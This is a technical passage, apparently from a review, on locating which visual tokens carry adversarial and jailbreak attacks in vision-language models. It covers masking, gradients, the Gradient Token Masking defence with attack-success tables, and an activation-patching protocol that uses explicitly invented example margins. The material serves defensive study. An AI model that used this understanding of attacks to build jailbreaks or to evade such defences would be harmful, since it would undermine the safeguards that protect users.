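A position can also matter even if masking it alone has no effect. If either of two distant patches is enough for the attack to succeed, masking one leaves the ASR at 100%, and a narrow masking window never covers both. Random masks reveal such pairs. If each patch is masked independently half the time, the attack always succeeds when the first patch is unmasked but only half the time when it is masked, because the second patch is also masked in half of those cases. *Steering Away from Harm* (2024) uses random masks of this kind on adversarial images to score how much each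 visual token contributes to a jailbreak.

Zeros are also an unusual input for a language model, so a mask may stop an attack just by disturbing the model. If masking the same positions in the clean image leaves the description of the cat intact, disturbance becomes a less likely explanation.

### Gradients with respect to each position

Masking needs a new run for every set of positions. A gradient covers all of them with one forward and one backward pass. The analyst computes how the target's log-probability responds to each visual vector $e_j$ and takes the length of the result:

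$$g_j = \left\|\nabla_{e_j} \ln p(\text{target answer})\right\|$$

A large $g_j$ means that a tiny change at position $j$ could alter the target's probability a lot, but it doesn't show that the attack made such a change there. The analyst can estimate how undoing the attack at position $j$ would change $\ln p$ by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the clean and adversarial runs at that position, $\nabla_{e_j} \ln p \cdot (e_j^{\text{clean}} - e_j^{\text{adv}})$. This estimate is good only if the model responds roughly linearly over that distance.

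The gradient of the log-probability also shrinks as the attack succeeds. With two competing words, it is proportional to $1-p$, so it is 50 times smaller at $p=0.99$ than at $p=0.50$. Using the margin between "dog" and "cat" instead of the log-probability avoids this.

A defender usually doesn't know the target answer and could use the first token the model generates instead. Zhang, Ma and colleagues point out that this misleads when the attacked and clean answers begin with the same word, such as "I". The model would have produced "I" anyway, so the gradient says little about the patches that change the rest of the answer. Their proof assumes that the model is almost certain of this word, and concludes that the clean and attacked gradients differ only by a small term. (Near-certainty also brings the shared part of the gradient close to zero, so the small term need not be negligible beside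 it.)

They use a score that involves no output word:

$$s_j = \left\|\nabla_{e_j} \|h_1\|_2\right\|_2$$

Here $h_1$ is the last-layer vector at the last input position. The score measures how strongly each visual vector affects the length of $h_1$. A theorem in the paper states that ranking positions by $s_j$ gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the gradient of the attacker's full loss. It needs several assumptions:

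- The model is nearly certain of the first token on the clean image, and the attacked answer starts with the same token.
- The attack succeeds while moving the visual vectors only slightly, and the model responds smoothly and almost linearly.
- The later answer tokens depend on the image mainly through $h_1$.
- The direction in which $h_1$ affects the loss on those tokens is roughly the direction of $h_1$ itself.

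The assumption of small movements is doubtful for some of the attacks in the paper, which had no limit on pixel changes. The assumption about later tokens conflicts with how these models work, because later positions never attend to last-layer vectors. Once the first answer token is fixed, changing $h_1$ alone does not change the probability of any later token, so the gradient described in the final assumption is zero.

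The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the score works. A likelier reason is that patches with a strong effect on $h_1$ also affect the lower-layer vectors that the answer does use.

### Gradient Token Masking as a defence

Zhang, Ma and colleagues built a defence on this score called Gradient Token Masking (GTM). It computes $s_j$ for every visual position and sets the highest-scoring 5% of the vectors to zero before the model answers. In LLaVA 1.5, that is about 29 of 576 vectors.

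| Attack | ASR without GTM | ASR with GTM |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' attack, average of five goals, Qwen2-VL | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| The same, Phi-3-Vision | 99.1% | 1.6% |
| The same, LLaVA 1.5 | 99.6% | 1.3% |
| Bailey and colleagues' attack, fixed sentence, 16/255 | 100% | 2.7% |
| The same, with a movable 320-pixel patch | 48.2% | 13.6% |
| Jailbreak images, 16/255 | 78.2% | 0.0% |
| UMK, a jailbreak that alters image and prompt | 98.2% | 24.6% |
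| JPS, a jailbreak that alters image and prompt | 99.1% | 10.0% |

GTM stops most attacks that rely only on small pixel changes. It is weaker when the attacker also controls the prompt, which is expected because GTM leaves the text unchanged.

It also performs poorly in the case that motivated the new score. When the attacked and clean answers began with the same token, 24.6% of attacks got through, compared with 30.9% for the version based on the first token's probability. When the first tokens differed, 0.9% got through with either version. These percentages are multiples of 1/110, which suggests 110 trials per figure. In that case, the new score stopped only seven more attacks than the old one, a difference that chance could easily produce if the trials were independent.

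The average time per answer rose only from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds, and memory use from 15.7 to 17.0 GiB. Zhang, Ma and colleagues report virtually no loss on the MM-Vet benchmark but show the scores only in a chart. Masking more than 5% of the vectors barely reduced the ASR further and began to harm performance on ordinary tasks. DiffPure, which cleans the image with a separate generative model, reduced the ASR to zero in all the tests of Wang and colleagues' attack, but it took 7.22 seconds per answer and often made text in pictures unreadable.

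The low success rates were measured against attackers who did not know about GTM. Zhang, Ma and colleagues leave attackers who do know about it to future work. The score depends on the image, which the attacker chooses, so the positions an attack relies on are not guaranteed to score highest.

The results show that attacks often depend causally on a small share of the visual positions. The paper doesn't report what those positions decode to, so it's unknown whether the target's probability rises there.

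### Activation patching between clean and adversarial runs

Activation patching replaces a vector with one from another run instead of removing it:

1. Run the clean image and store the vectors at every position and layer.
2. Run the adversarial image with the same prompt and record the margin of "dog" over "cat" in the answer.
3. Run the adversarial image again, but overwrite the vector at one position and layer with the stored clean one. The remaining layers then compute as usual.
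4. Measure how much of the attack's effect has gone.

With $M$ as the margin, the share of the effect removed is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{adv}} - M_{\text{patched}}}{M_{\text{adv}} - M_{\text{clean}}}$$

An $R$ of 1 means the patch removed the whole effect, and 0 means it removed none of it, though $R$ can fall outside this range. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses an equivalent ratio and computes the margin between complete answers with teacher forcing, so that the margin for multi-token answers doesn't depend only on their first tokens.

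Copying clean vectors into the adversarial run tests whether the attack needs the altered vectors, and copying adversarial vectors into the clean run tests whether they are enough to produce its effect. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) patches in both directions between two prompts about the same picture.

An attack already provides a pair of runs, one clean and one adversarial, whereas most patching studies of VLMs have to construct theirs. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough noise to all visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the image itself. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) avoids noise by pairing the image with a different one, such as a puppy with a goat.

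Even so, no published study appears to have patched activations between the clean and adversarial versions of an image in a text-generating VLM.

The closest studies intervene on particular attention heads or internal features while a model processes an attacked image. In CLIP, *Dyslexify* (2025) shifted the attention of selected heads away from the image patches, which weakened attacks that write a misleading word on the picture, while shifting it towards the patches strengthened them. A similar intervention in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) improved classification under such attacks by up to 46.9% and reduced general accuracy by at most 1%. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) looks for an internal feature that becomes active when an adversarial patch is in a robot's view, then suppresses it. These studies do not establish which positions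 carry an attack's effect to the answer.

### How the layer and the set of positions affect patching

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used activation patching on nine VLMs, with pictures such as a blue banana. They replaced vectors in the run on the blue banana with those from a run on a yellow one, at a layer chosen with the logit lens. Replacing the vectors at all positions changed the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in 60% to 84% of cases. Replacing only the vector at the last input position did so in 0% to 1%.

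The high figure is little evidence about the chosen layer. If every vector at any layer is replaced with its counterpart from the yellow-banana run, the remaining layers receive exactly what they received in that run, so the first answer token must be the same. The low figure is specific to the chosen layer. The same patch after the last layer would transfer the first answer token completely, so a failed patch at an earlier layer means only that the colour had not yet reached that position.

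Their comparison of image and text positions is more informative. Replacing only the text vectors changed the answer in 0% to 2% of cases. Replacing only the image vectors produced nearly all the changes in most models, but only 70% of them in the smaller Qwen2-VL.

This is hard to reconcile with the attention-knockout experiments by Zhang, Yadav and colleagues. They found that in LLaVA-1.5-13B, most of the image information that mattered had moved to the question tokens by about layer 10 of 40. In the same model, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the visual answer overtook the expected one at around layer 21 on average, and that patching the text positions had no effect. Either Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched well before layer 21, or image information takes a different route when the question is about an unusual colour. Testing the same examples at every layer would show which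 explanation is correct.

Studies of single positions suggest that a patch can be influential without showing the object. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) restored one visual token at a time in CLIP and compared each token's effect with how much its patch overlapped the object. The correlation was 0.062 in CLIP and ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09 in larger VLMs.

The overlap measure exaggerates this mismatch. It divides the area shared by the patch and the object box by their combined area, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. One influential token presented as far from the target has an overlap of 0.049, which is consistent with a patch completely inside the object box. Other influential tokens had no overlap, which does support the claim.

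The recovered score also depended on the type of corruption. In Qwen-2.5, the most influential token recovered on average 54% of the lost score with one kind of noise and 80% with blur. Results from noise or blur may therefore not carry over to attacks, so an analyst who wants to explain an attack should patch between the clean and attacked images.

### A protocol that combines the profile with an intervention

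The likelihood profile can suggest where to intervene, and patching can then test the suggestion.

1. Compute the likelihood profile on one half of the images, with the usual controls. Use it to settle the layers and a rule for choosing positions, such as the 20 patches where "dog" gained most. Choose a second set by gradient, so that the test doesn't depend on what the patches decode to. Apply both rules unchanged to the other half.
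2. Check the software. Copying a run's own vectors back into it should change nothing. Copying the clean vectors at all input positions of one layer should reproduce the clean distribution for the first answer token.
3. Copy the clean vectors into the adversarial run for each set, at several depths, and compute $R$. In a model like Qwen3-VL, which adds image features again in its first three layers, a patch at the input alone leaves part of the attack in place.
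4. Repeat with random positions, with positions whose vectors the attack moved equally far, and with vectors from an unrelated photograph. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that work on patching methods stresses such controls and the choice of donor run.
5. Copy the adversarial vectors into the clean run at the same positions.
6. Let the model answer freely after each patch. An answer that returns to "cat" is better evidence than one that merely stops mentioning a dog.

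The invented margins below continue the earlier example, in which the attack raised the margin of "dog" over "cat" from −6.55 to 1.79 at the last input position.

| Visual vectors restored before the first layer | Margin | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.79 | 0 |
| 20 random patches | 1.60 | 0.02 |
| 20 patches where "dog" gained most | 1.20 | 0.07 |
| 20 patches with the largest gradient | −4.50 | 0.75 |
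| all patches | −6.55 | 1 |

In this case, the patches that decode to "dog" carry a real trace of the attack but contribute little to the answer, which depends mostly on patches the profile would not have flagged. If restoring the "dog" patches had given 0.75 instead, the profile would have identified positions the attack depends on. If no small set of patches had much effect when restored, the attack would be spread over many patches or work through several redundant routes.

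Suppose the reverse patch, which copies the 20 adversarial vectors with the largest gradient into the clean run, raises the margin only from −6.55 to −5.00. Those 20 image patches reproduce 19% of the attack's effect by themselves, but removing them eliminates 75% of it, so they work mainly in combination with other altered patches.
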